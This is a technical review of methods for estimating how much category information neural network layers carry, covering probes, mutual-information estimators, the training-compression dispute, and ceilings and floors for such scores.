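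At earlier layers, the logit lens is a readout the model never uses. Later layers may convert the information into a form the output matrix can decode, so a large gap does not mean the information goes unused. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they focus on changes in the gap during training. This helps if the probe's shortfall stays about the same. When choosing how strongly to penalise the probe's weights, they accepted scores of up to 0.27 to 0.34 nats in either direction on shuffled targets, where the score should be zero. Such errors may partly cancel when two models are compared, but they are several times larger than the reported changes in the decodable score. The drop of 0.83 nats in the used score is much larger and does not depend on a fitted probe.

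Even when measured exactly, the gap between the output layer's loss and a probe's loss is not the same as the information the output layer loses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. A layer contains a balanced binary label. The output layer always gives category 0 a score of 0, and it gives category 1 a score of −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when the label is 1. The model therefore always chooses category 0, but category 1's score still reveals the label. When the scores are converted into probabilities, the average loss is 0.72 nats. A perfect probe has a loss of zero, so the gap is 0.72 nats even though the output has lost no information. Adding 1.5 to category 1's score would make every choice correct.

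They also compared decoders trained on the final hidden state with decoders trained on the output scores of Pythia-1.4B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The task was to remember which of several items belonged to a given name. On examples the fully trained model got wrong, the two decoders' losses differed by only 0.007, with a confidence interval that included zero. At an early checkpoint, the decoder trained on the output scores had a loss 1.81 lower. Ideal decoders could not produce this result, because the scores are computed from the hidden state. The state decoder must have been too weak or had too little data, as there were only 20 training examples per class.

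*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model's readout without a new probe, by applying the output matrix from one checkpoint to the hidden states from another. Because the hidden states stay the same, any change in loss comes from the readout. For Pythia-1B after 256 training steps, the output matrix from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50 nats, so at least that much of the original loss was due to the readout rather than to information missing from the states. At step 512, the same matrix lowered the loss by only 0.15 nats. A large improvement shows that the original readout decoded the states poorly, but a small one may only mean that the other matrix decodes them about as poorly.

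### Whether the score still describes the representation

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) treats decodability as a joint property of a representation, a readout family and a tolerated error. On this view, it makes no sense to say how much usable information a layer contains without naming the readout family. The reversal between the ordered and scrambled layers shows that a researcher could choose the family that gives the preferred result.

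Hewitt and colleagues accept that the measure depends on the chosen family of readouts, and argue that mutual information is the wrong target for probing. They regard the family as a hypothesis about how the layer encodes a property, and think researchers should choose it for reasons other than the resulting score. Almudévar and Ortega call the choice a "design freedom" because different applications have different limits. In their experiments, the same pairs of layers looked more similar as the allowed maps became more flexible.

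If the data and the family of readouts are fixed, usable information depends only on the representation, so it measures the representation relative to that family. Mutual information is also relative to a family, one that places no limits on the readout. A ranking of representations is more convincing if the family was chosen in advance and the ranking holds for several reasonable families.

The score depends on the best readout in the family, so it does not describe how the network itself uses the layer. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that each have 1 bit of usable information for the same family, although one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time.

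*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a grammar test of a language model with 14 billion parameters. A trained probe reached an accuracy of 1.000, while the model's answers and a direct reading through its output layer both reached 0.792. The paper argues that probe capacity cannot explain the gap, since the output layer is not a trained probe. This answers the objection for the 0.792 figure, but the 1.000 figure remains open to it because it comes from a trained probe.

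A layer can also score high when the category accounts for little of the variation in its activity. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examined speech models, including one trained to identify speakers. A probe could recover phonetic information from that model's top layers, but phonetic features accounted for a negligible share of the variation in those layers.

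## Other estimators and where they fail

Besides training a readout, researchers estimate I(Y;R) by counting how often activities and categories occur together, comparing distances between activities, training networks to tell true pairs from shuffled ones, or modeling the distribution of the activities. The readout's held-out cross-entropy gives a lower bound on average, but several of the other methods can either overestimate or underestimate I(Y;R).

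### Counting after binning

The simplest method divides the range of each unit into intervals, or bins, and treats all activities in the same combination of bins as a single value q. Frequencies in the data then replace the probabilities:

Î(Y;R) = Σ p̂(y,q) ln [p̂(y,q) / (p̂(y) p̂(q))]

*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) describes an estimator used in speech research that groups the activations into clusters and then counts how often each cluster occurs with each speech sound or word.

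Wide bins merge activities that have different category probabilities, which lowers the estimate. Narrow bins contain few examples each, so chance patterns raise the estimate. If every example has its own bin, each bin contains a single label and the estimate equals H(Y), whatever the layer contains. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, looked for the best bin size on artificial data whose true mutual information was known. Two datasets had 10,000 points each and the same category frequencies, but the best bins held about 100 points in one and about 600 in the other. The difference came from the shape of the distributions, which a user does not know in advance.

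The number of bins also grows exponentially with the number of units. A layer of D binary units has 2^D possible patterns. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) conclude in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* that counting patterns reliably estimates such a layer's entropy for up to seven units with 800 examples, and up to ten units with 10,000. In wider layers, the estimate approaches log₂ N bits for N examples, the value it takes when no pattern occurs twice.

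Estimating the information a layer carries about the category takes more data than estimating the layer's entropy, because the examples of each pattern are divided among the categories. Suppose ten on-off units are unrelated to the category and all 1,024 patterns are equally common. With 10,000 examples from ten equally frequent categories, the estimate from raw counts averages about 0.53 nats, although the true value is zero. Trained layers often use far fewer patterns, which makes the error smaller. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels gives a rough estimate of the error.

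Kernel density estimators replace the bins with a bell-shaped bump around each activity, which amounts to adding Gaussian noise. The width of the bump matters as much as the width of a bin. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) cites an estimate of about 1 bit for the last layer of a digit classifier with 96.93% accuracy. Fano's inequality, which converts an accuracy into a minimum amount of information, implies that the layer carries at least 3.0 bits. Geiger suggests that the bumps may have been too wide.

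### The dispute over compression during training

The best-known binned estimates are of I(S;R), the information about the whole input, and they started a dispute in 2017 that is still unsettled. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network of tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, on 4,096 artificial inputs. They divided each unit's range into 30 bins and tracked I(S;R) and I(Y;R) during training. The estimate of I(Y;R) rose quickly, and then the estimate of I(S;R) slowly fell. They concluded that training first fits the labels and then compresses the input, and they linked this compression to good performance on new data.

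According to Geiger, Saxe and colleagues found compression with tanh units but not with ReLU units. During training, tanh activities move towards the two ends of their range and occupy fewer bins, whereas ReLU activities have no upper limit and spread out. Compression also appeared in a badly overfitted tanh network, so it did not guarantee good performance on new data. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used bins that adapt to the activities and argued that fixed bins underestimate compression. With adaptive bins, some ReLU networks showed compression, but the average over many random starting points did not.

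In a noise-free network, the true I(S;R) is typically infinite for continuous inputs and constant for a finite set of inputs, so it can't show how the representation changes during training. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimate measures clustering instead. As training moves examples of the same class closer together, more of them share a bin, and the estimate falls. Geiger adds that estimates from different methods are not comparable, even if their graphs have the same axis labels.

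I(Y;R) is always finite because it cannot exceed ln M for M categories, but clustering also affects its binned estimate. The estimate reaches H(Y) once each category occupies its own bins, even if an injective layer carried the same category information before the clusters formed.

Nothnagel and Geiger revisited the dispute using networks whose hidden units are either on or off, which makes I(S;R) finite, and measured only small layers. They trained 375 networks on four datasets. In most of their experiments, the estimate of I(S;R) ended at least 25% below its peak. In one digit classifier, it ended just above log₂ 10 bits, which suggests that the layer produced about one pattern per digit. However, the rank correlation between the final I(S;R) and accuracy on held-out data ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the architecture and dataset. Compression accompanied higher accuracy in some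 settings and lower in others. One reason is that a layer can compress its input by losing information about the category.

### Nearest-neighbour estimators

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid bins by letting the data determine the size of each neighbourhood. Ross adapted the idea to a discrete label and a continuous number or vector. For each example, the method finds the k-th nearest example with the same label, usually with k = 3. It then counts how many examples of any label lie within that distance, including the k-th neighbour itself. If this count is m, the example contributes

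ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

where N is the number of examples, N_y is the number with the same label, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The estimate is the average contribution over all examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples in ten equally frequent classes. If an example's third-nearest neighbour with the same label is also its third-nearest overall, the example contributes 2.31 nats, about ln 10. If that neighbour is the sixth-nearest overall, half of the neighbourhood belongs to other classes, and the contribution drops to 1.52 nats. In a layer unrelated to the category, the neighbour's overall rank, m, is typically around 30, and the contributions average about zero.

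The method is fast and, in Ross's tests on one-dimensional data, more accurate than binning unless the user happened to choose the right bin size. It uses the same neighbourhood for both counts, so most of the error in measuring the neighbourhood's volume cancels. *Information Theory Filters for Wavelet Packet Coefficient Selection*, a 2011 paper on identifying corrosion from sound, instead estimates the entropy of all activities and the average entropy within each class separately, then subtracts the second from the first. Each entropy contains the average log distance to a neighbour, multiplied by the number of units. In a layer with 512 units, an error of 0.01 in one of these averages shifts the result by 5.1 nats, more than twice the maximum for ten classes.

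All nearest-neighbour methods depend on the choice of distance measure, even though I(Y;R) does not. If a unit unrelated to the category takes values a hundred times larger than the others, it determines which examples count as neighbours, and the estimate falls even though the layer contains the same information. In wide layers, even the nearest neighbours may be so far away that the category probabilities change within the neighbourhood.

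ReLU units cause a further problem because the standard methods assume that activities never coincide, whereas these units output exactly zero for many inputs and a continuous range of values for the rest. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) handles such mixtures by checking whether the distance to the k-th neighbour is zero. If it is, the method replaces k with the number of coinciding examples. The paper proves that the estimate converges to the true value as the data grow, if k grows at a suitable rate. In its experiments, the method was more accurate than adding a little noise or rounding the values first.

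### Contrastive and variational estimators

MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE train a network called a critic to assign a score T(y,r) to each pair of label and activity. The critic learns to give high scores to true pairs and low scores to pairs with shuffled labels. If E is the average over true pairs and E₀ the average over shuffled pairs, the estimates are

MINE: E[T] − ln E₀[e^T]

NWJ: E[T] − E₀[e^(T−1)]

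InfoNCE: average over i of ln { e^T(yᵢ,rᵢ) / [(1/K) Σⱼ e^T(yⱼ,rᵢ)] }

In the last formula, which pairs each activity with every label in the batch, i and j index the batch's K pairs. For all three estimators, an ideal critic is ln [P(y|r)/P(y)], plus 1 for NWJ.

When one of the variables is a category, such a critic amounts to a classifier. Setting T = ln [g(y|r)/P(y)] makes E₀[e^T] equal to 1, and MINE's formula becomes H(Y) − L, the bound from a trained readout. Any other critic also defines a readout, obtained by multiplying P(y) by e^T and dividing by the sum of these products over the M categories. This readout's expected bound is at least as high as the MINE or NWJ value for the same critic, because the readout corrects the critic's scale separately for each activity, whereas MINE and NWJ apply one correction to all activities. MINE and NWJ are more useful when neither variable is a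 short list of values, for instance when comparing two images.

A few shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the exponential average in MINE and NWJ, so the estimates fluctuate. When MINE approximates this average from a sample, its estimate is no longer a strict lower bound on the mutual information. SMILE, a variant of MINE, limits the scores before taking the exponential, but this can bias the estimate upward. In experiments by Abdelaleem and colleagues, SMILE overestimated a true value of 8 bits by a wide margin, and the error grew with the amount of data.

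InfoNCE estimates fluctuate less but cannot exceed ln K, where K is the number of pairs in a batch. With batches of 128 pairs, the limit is 4.85 nats, which is above the entropy of 100 equally frequent classes (4.61 nats) but below that of 1,000 (6.91 nats). *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) introduces a variant whose estimates followed true values from 2 to 10 bits with batches of 64, where ordinary InfoNCE cannot exceed 6 bits.

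In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained one network that takes a whole dataset as input and predicts its mutual information, so there is no need to fit a new critic for each dataset. They trained it on data from 625,000 artificial distributions whose mutual information was known. The network also outputs an uncertainty interval, which was more reliable than a bootstrap interval in their tests. The network performed well on types of distribution that were not in its training data, but hidden layers may differ from the artificial data in other ways.

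### Generative estimators

Generative estimators model the distribution of the activities and calculate the information from the model. MINDE, one of the newer methods, uses a diffusion model. It gradually adds noise to the activities and trains a network to estimate the score, the direction in which the probability density increases fastest. The network does this once with the label and once without it. For a category and a layer, the estimate has the form

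Î(Y;R) = ½ ∫ E‖s(r,t|y) − s(r,t)‖² dt

where t is the diffusion time, which determines the amount of noise, and s is the score. If the label makes no difference to the score, the estimate is zero.

The main advantage of generative methods is that they can measure very large amounts of information. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), MINDE recovered about 100 of 128 nats in a test with 64-dimensional Gaussian data, but category information never gets near such values. MINDE also has to learn all the variation in the activities, including variation from lighting, background and anything else unrelated to the category. With little data, it tended to overestimate. It always works with somewhat noisy activities, so it can miss information in very fine differences between them.

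### Results on pairs of images

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues published a benchmark of nearest-neighbour, variational and generative estimators and found that none was best in every case. In one group of tests, each example is a pair of images linked only through their classes. If each image determines its class, the mutual information between the images equals that between their class labels, which the researchers can set in advance. For ten equally frequent classes, this information is at most 2.3 nats.

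The table gives each estimator's error in nats when the true value was 2.3. KSG and WKL are nearest-neighbour methods. The conditional version of MINDE models one image given the other, and the joint version models both together.

| Estimator | MNIST, raw pixels | CIFAR-10, 16 features | CIFAR-10, 512 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| WKL | too slow | 2.30 | too slow |
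| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE, conditional | 0.51 | 0.12 | unstable |
| MINDE, joint | unstable | 6.50 | unstable |

The CIFAR-10 features came from a trained image network, which had already made the classes easy to separate. On the original CIFAR-10 pixels, the variational estimators failed completely. Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend compressing the data before estimation, even for neural methods. But compression can discard category information, so a low estimate may be due to information lost in compression rather than information missing from the layer.

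The small errors on the CIFAR-10 features are more relevant to a classifier's last hidden layers, while the large errors on raw pixels suggest that estimates for early layers may be unreliable. In other tests with low-dimensional artificial data, nearest-neighbour methods beat variational ones, especially when the true mutual information was high, and needed far less computation.

### How much data an estimate needs

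Without assumptions about the distribution, N examples cannot support an estimate of mutual information above ln N, whichever estimator is used. Foresti and colleagues illustrate this with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a second variable that records which of n equal intervals it falls into. The information between them is ln n, and observing every interval takes at least n examples. The number of examples therefore has to grow at least exponentially with the information.

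This limit is severe for I(S;R), because an estimate of 100 nats would need more than 10⁴³ examples. Category information is at most ln M, or 6.9 nats for 1,000 classes, so the minimum is only 1,000 examples. Accurate estimates usually need many more, because the difficulty also depends on how the layer encodes the category.

Abdelaleem and colleagues estimated the mutual information between pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits. When 10 underlying dimensions carried the shared information, 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate. With 100 dimensions, the estimate recovered only part of the 4 bits even from about 100,000 samples. With 500 dimensions, the estimate stayed far below the true value.

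When Y is one of M categories, the M − 1 independent probabilities in P(Y|r) contain everything the layer reveals about it, so nine dimensions are enough for ten classes. But an estimator has to learn to compute these probabilities from the activity, which can take a lot of data. In tests by Abdelaleem and colleagues with pairs of noisy CIFAR images, estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 pairs. With features from an already trained network, the estimates levelled off quickly at about 3 bits for CIFAR-10 and 4 bits for CIFAR-100, compared with maxima of 3.3 and 6.6 bits. The researchers attribute the low value for CIFAR-100 to similarities between its classes, but the trained network may also have discarded some of the information.

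Their June 2025 protocol checks for these problems. The critic converts each variable into a vector, starting with a single number. The user lengthens the vectors until the estimate stops rising, which shows that the critic has enough dimensions. For each length, the user stops training at the highest held-out value and checks that the estimate changes linearly as the dataset shrinks. If InfoNCE levels off near ln K, the protocol recommends larger batches or a version of SMILE that adds noise to the vectors and penalises overly detailed ones. This version remained accurate at 8 bits, where ordinary SMILE failed.

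The checks assume that the critic is flexible enough to capture the full relationship between the categories and the hidden layer. A critic that consistently misses part of this relationship can also produce a straight line, and the estimate is then too low despite a narrow error bar.

### Differences near the maximum

The upper limit of ln M makes category information easier to estimate but compresses the differences between good layers. Suppose there are ten equally frequent classes, and an ideal observer makes 2% errors from one layer and 1% from another. If the observer is equally doubtful about every image and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the layers carry 2.161 and 2.225 nats. Halving the error rate therefore adds only 0.064 nats.

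MINE's error of 0.40 nats on the MNIST pairs is six times as large as the difference. The protocol's margin of ±0.12 bits (±0.083 nats) on noisy digits is also larger than the difference. Even an error of 0.02 nats, typical of the good results on CIFAR-10 features, would be almost a third of the difference.

Also reporting the remaining uncertainty H(Y|R), which is 0.142 nats for the first layer and 0.078 for the second, makes the difference easier to see but does not make the estimates more accurate. Testing both layers on the same large set of images reduces the random error in the comparison. Finer categories, such as dog breeds instead of cats and dogs, can move the scores away from the maximum, but they also change what the score measures.

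### Sampling from a model of the units

Another approach is to assume a simple model of how each unit responds and calculate the information from the model. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Li, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) does this for large recordings from animal brains. In one experiment, researchers recorded 8,991 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse viewed gratings in 32 orientations. The orientations are the categories, so the mutual information is at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Each neuron counts as either active or silent in each presentation.

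Even a hundred such neurons have too many possible patterns to count. Li and colleagues assume that the neurons are independent once the stimulus is known, so the probability of a pattern is the product of the single-neuron probabilities:

P(r|y) = P(r₁|y) × P(r₂|y) × … × P(rₙ|y)

The method only requires estimating how often each neuron fires for each stimulus. It then draws a stimulus y at random, draws a pattern r from the model, and computes log₂ [P(r|y)/P(r)], where P(r) is the pattern's probability averaged over the stimuli. The estimate is the mean over 10,000 draws. Because the firing probabilities come from a limited number of presentations, the researchers repeated the calculation on parts of the data and extrapolated to an infinite amount, which changed the estimates only slightly.

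Sixty-three randomly chosen neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty about the orientation, and 613 brought the estimate to within 1% of 5 bits. For natural images, the numbers were 71 and 513. In a recording of 1,485 neurons from the hippocampus, where the category was the animal's position, even the full population did not get within 1%. In each recording, the remaining uncertainty fell roughly exponentially with the number of neurons.

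Noise correlations are fluctuations that neurons share even when the stimulus stays the same, and they could make estimates from a model that assumes independent noise too high or too low. Suppose two neurons each indicate the right one of two stimuli 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, together they carry 0.742 bits. If they always make the same errors, the second neuron adds nothing and the true value is 0.531 bits, but the independent model still gives 0.742. Now suppose the second neuron fires exactly when the first is wrong. Alone it carries no information about the stimulus, but the pair identifies the stimulus with certainty, so the true value is 1 bit, while the independent model gives 0.531.

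The independent model predicted the correlations between neurons well for the gratings, less well for natural images, and poorly for 53 neurons from a salamander's retina. The figure of 613 neurons therefore has better support than the retinal result. But even weak correlations can add up when hundreds of neurons share them. Li and colleagues describe models with noise correlations as an important next step.

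The assumption is harder to defend for a layer of an image classifier, because the variation within a category comes from differences between photographs, such as pose and lighting, which affect many units at once.

### Estimates that rise with depth

Many studies report estimates of category information that increase from one layer to the next. If each layer receives its data only from the layer before, the data processing inequality rules out a true increase, so the rise must come from the estimator or from random error.

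In an appendix to the thesis *A Viscosity Semigroup Framework for Stable Image Reconstruction*, Oberoi (2026) trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST digits and tracked a stand-in for I(Y;R) across their layers. It rose with depth in both networks. Oberoi interprets the rise as the category becoming more accessible to the chosen estimator, and explicitly not as an increase in true information.

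In a related experiment in the same appendix, on a network that balances a pole, Oberoi binned each unit's activities, estimated the unit's information about the network's chosen action, and averaged the estimates over the units. This average can rise even when the layer's total information stays the same. In Tavakoli and Bose's example of a noisy product of two signs, a layer containing the two signs and a following layer with a single unit for their product each carry 0.531 bits in total, but the average per unit is zero in the first layer and 0.531 bits in the second.

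Binning whole layers can have the same effect. Geiger points out that the layers of a network form a chain but their binned versions do not, because each layer passes its exact activities to the next. Detail that the bins erase in one layer can therefore reappear in the next. Layer width also matters, because more units give more combinations of bins. In a network where a two-unit layer fed into a twelve-unit layer, the binned estimate of I(S;R) was higher for the twelve-unit layer throughout training.

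### Choosing an estimator

| Situation | Estimator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wide layer with known categories | Trained readout with held-out cross-entropy | The bound may be far below the true value |
| A few on-off units and many examples of each pattern | Counting | Chance patterns raise the estimate; compare with shuffled labels |
| A few continuous units, or a layer compressed to about 16 features | Nearest neighbours with the same label | The result depends on the scale of the units, and compression may lose information |
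| A few units with many exact zeros | The mixture estimator of Gao and colleagues | Distances become unreliable in wide layers |
| Two images or two layers instead of a category and a layer | InfoNCE with the checks of Abdelaleem and colleagues | The estimate cannot exceed ln K |
| Very large amounts of information between continuous variables | Conditional MINDE | It needs a lot of data and may be unstable |
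| Noisy units that are independent given the category | Sampling from a model of the units | Noise correlations can raise or lower the true value |
| Two layers close to the maximum | Trained readouts tested on the same large set of images | The difference may be smaller than the error |
| I(S;R) in a noise-free network with continuous inputs | None, until the user specifies noise or rounding | Estimates reflect clustering and scale |

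## Comparing a layer with the raw input

To turn a layer's score into a measure of loss, one needs the ceiling I(Y;S). In terms of conditional entropies,

coding cost = H(Y|R) − H(Y|S)

A trained readout's cross-entropy estimates H(Y|R), but it is too high to the extent that the readout's probabilities differ from the true category probabilities given the layer. H(Y|S), the uncertainty about the category that remains given the whole input, is harder to estimate. In the earlier ten-class example, the recalibrated readout's cross-entropy of 0.25 nats could come entirely from ambiguous images or entirely from the layer and its readout.

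### One label per input

Most datasets give each input a single label, which doesn't show how uncertain that label was. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate the problem with X-ray scans. A model gives a large group of scans a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, in which case H(Y|S) is 1 bit. Alternatively, half of the scans may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart. H(Y|S) is then zero. With one label per scan, half of the labels are positive in both cases.

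A second, independent opinion on each scan resolves this, because two doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also lists repeated measurements and crowdsourcing as ways to observe label uncertainty. But some labels, such as a patient's actual outcome, occur only once. Even when several people label each input, standard data pipelines often keep only the majority vote, as *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) points out.

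Without repeated labels, one can pool the labels of similar inputs, assuming that their category probabilities are similar too. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) used artificial two-class data to test such methods for estimating the Bayes error, the error rate of an ideal observer. A nearest-neighbour method was the most accurate, but it needed at least 1,000 examples per class to get the 95% range of its error below 5%. It needed 2,500 when the inputs had four features, far fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

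The Bayes error also leaves the entropy partly open. For two categories and a Bayes error of e,

2e ≤ H(Y|S) ≤ e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)) bits

With e = 0.1, H(Y|S) lies between 0.2 and 0.469 bits. It is 0.469 if every input is equally doubtful, and 0.2 if a fifth of the inputs are equally likely to belong to either category and the category of the rest is certain.

### Estimating the ceiling

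With artificial data, the researcher chooses the distributions and can calculate P(y|s) with Bayes' rule. The ceiling is then exact, but only for the labels that the generator assigns. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) had people relabel artificially generated ambiguous digits. For about a third of the digits, the majority chose a label different from the original.

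For real data, several annotators can label each input. The shares of annotators who choose each category form the input's soft label, and the average entropy of the soft labels estimates H(Y|S). CIFAR-10H provides about 50 annotations for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Ahdritz and colleagues report a mean entropy of 0.17. If that is in nats, the ceiling is 2.303 − 0.17 = 2.13 nats.

With too few annotators, the estimated entropy is too low on average, which makes the ceiling too high. Suppose annotators are equally likely to put an image in either of two categories. Two annotators agree half of the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and otherwise the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, although the true value is 1 bit. With 50 annotators, the average is about 0.99 bits. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and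 calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a similar result for the Bayes error with two classes. The estimate is never too high on average, and its shortfall shrinks with more annotators, quickly for clear images and slowly for those near 50%. For CIFAR-10 divided into animals and other objects, the paper shows that 50 labels per image understate the Bayes error by at most 0.28 percentage points on average.

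Predicting the entropy of annotators' labels takes more annotators per item than predicting some other quantities. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) studied a three-class task in which people judge how two sentences are logically related. Three annotators per item gave 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but only 51% of the possible improvement in how well predicted entropies tracked the annotators' entropies. Twenty annotators per item raised the entropy figure to 89%.

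Annotators can also make the ceiling too low if they have less information than whoever assigned the original labels. The creators of CIFAR-10 found images by searching the internet for each class name, then shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw the shrunken versions. Ushio and colleagues used these annotations to estimate the Bayes error for distinguishing animals from other objects, and their estimate was higher than the 0.05% test error of a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier. Except by chance, no classifier can do better than the ideal observer, so the annotators' disagreement must overstate the uncertainty of the dataset's own labels. The disagreement may still correctly measure the uncertainty of a different category variable, the answer a random annotator would give.

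They correct for this with isotonic calibration. The method sorts the images by their soft labels, then replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the dataset's own labels in squared error. If the annotators rank the images correctly, the estimated Bayes error converges to the true one as the number of images grows, however distorted the annotators' percentages are. Calibration without a correct ranking is not enough, because a constant output of 50% can be perfectly calibrated but always gives an estimate of 50%.

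The true Bayes error of real data is unknown, so the estimates were tested with FeeBee, which adds known label noise and checks whether the estimate responds correctly. For example, if the Bayes error is 2% and one label in ten is flipped at random, the estimate should rise to 11.6%. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve, were among the best methods on most of the six datasets. Beta calibration, another curve-fitting method, had an error score more than 30 times that of isotonic calibration on a dataset of clothing images.

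*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends the approach to two measures that suit rare categories better, the average of the two classes' error rates and the AUROC. Both papers cover only two-class problems, and their guarantees apply to these performance measures rather than to entropy. One could also put the calibrated probabilities into the entropy formula, but the method would first need a multi-class version to handle ten classes.

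Another option is to train the strongest available classifier on the raw input. Its expected cross-entropy L equals H(Y|S) plus a nonnegative KL divergence, so H(Y) − L is a lower bound on the ceiling, I(Y;S). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives the same decomposition. The classifier can be trained on far more data than the network under study, as long as the test inputs are new to it. A lower bound for any layer of any network that receives the same input is also a lower bound on I(Y;S), so the best choice is the highest one available.

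Finally, H(Y) is an upper bound on the ceiling, which is the mutual information between the raw input and the category. Suppose a larger classifier reaches a cross-entropy of 0.10 nats on the ten-class images. The ceiling then lies between H(Y) − 0.10 = 2.20 nats and H(Y) = 2.303 nats, so the layer's 2.05 nats are between 89% and 93% of it.

| Ceiling | Usual error | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
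| Calculation from known distributions | None | Always, for the generator's own labels |
| A few human labels per input | Too high | With many independent labels from the same source as Y |
| Human labels from people who see less than the original labellers | Too low | If Y is defined as these people's answer |
| Strongest classifier on the input | Too low | If its predictions equal P(y\|s) |
| H(Y) | Too high | If every input determines its category |

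A ceiling that is too high exaggerates the layer's loss, and one that is too low hides part of it.

### The floor and the share of headroom

A layer can come close to the ceiling even if the network has done little. If most photographs of polar bears are bright and most photographs of brown bears are dark, the average brightness already gives away much of the category. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each score with a floor as well as a ceiling. The floor is the information about the category available from a stated set O of simple input features. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. Written for category information, the share of the headroom that a layer recovers is

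share = [I(Y;R) − I(Y;O)] / [I(Y;S) − I(Y;O)]

This share is one minus the ratio of the coding cost to the headroom. A share of 1 means the layer has lost no category information, and a share of 0 means it does no better than the simple features. The share can be negative, because a layer may discard the simple features without replacing them with anything as informative.

With an ideal observer, every injective layer has a share of 1, so the share distinguishes such layers only if noise or a limited readout affects the scores. The floor has the same limitation, because counts of short letter sequences often identify a place name almost completely, and an ideal observer could learn nearly as much from them as from the name. Garg's floors measure what trained readouts extract from such counts.

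Garg uses explained variance (R², the fraction of a target's variance that a readout predicts) for numerical targets and accuracy for categories. The choice of unit affects the result. For a balanced two-way label, suppose the floor is 80% accuracy, the layer reaches 90% and the ceiling is 100%. The layer's share of the gap between floor and ceiling is then 50%. If all answers at a given accuracy are equally likely to be wrong, these accuracies correspond to 0.278, 0.531 and 1 bit of information, and the share is 35%.

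The following example uses invented information values, in bits, for two layers from different networks. Each dataset has four equally frequent classes, so H(Y) is 2 bits.

| | Layer A, animal photographs | Layer B, X-ray scans |
|---|---|---|
| Layer's information | 1.80 | 1.10 |
| Floor | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Ceiling | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Headroom | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share recovered | 60% | 90% |

Layer A carries far more category information, but simple colour features already provide most of it. Layer B keeps nearly all the category information in the scans that their simple features don't provide. The raw score measures how well one could classify the inputs from the layer, while the share measures how much of the category information beyond simple features the network has kept.

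### Changes in the data

A score can also fall because the data have become less informative. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to perform meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies of the same effect. Each example contains 32 simulated studies, and the network receives each study's estimate of the effect and its sampling variance σᵢ², the variance due to the study's limited size. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance τ² that the network isn't given. It has to infer τ² from the scatter of the estimates to weight the studies correctly.

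The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision:

T = ln Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

The floor is how well the sampling variances alone predict T, and the ceiling is how well the variances and estimates together predict it. Both can be calculated by numerical integration because Garg generated the data. Garg then tested the networks on data that varied mainly because of sampling noise. The table gives the explained variance for the largest network, averaged over five training runs.

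| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling fell even more steeply, so the share rose slightly, by an amount within the variation between training runs. On their own, the drop in score and the twelvefold rise in the network's prediction error would suggest a damaged representation. The result was similar when the target was τ² itself. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.34 and the ceiling from 0.76 to 0.40, while the share went from 0.84 to 0.85. In conditional probing, which has no ceiling, the gain over the sampling variances dropped by about half.

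Garg proves that headroom can vanish either because the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor towards the ceiling, or because the input hardly reveals that quantity, which lowers the ceiling towards the floor. In the meta-analysis, the drop in the ceiling accounted for most of the change.

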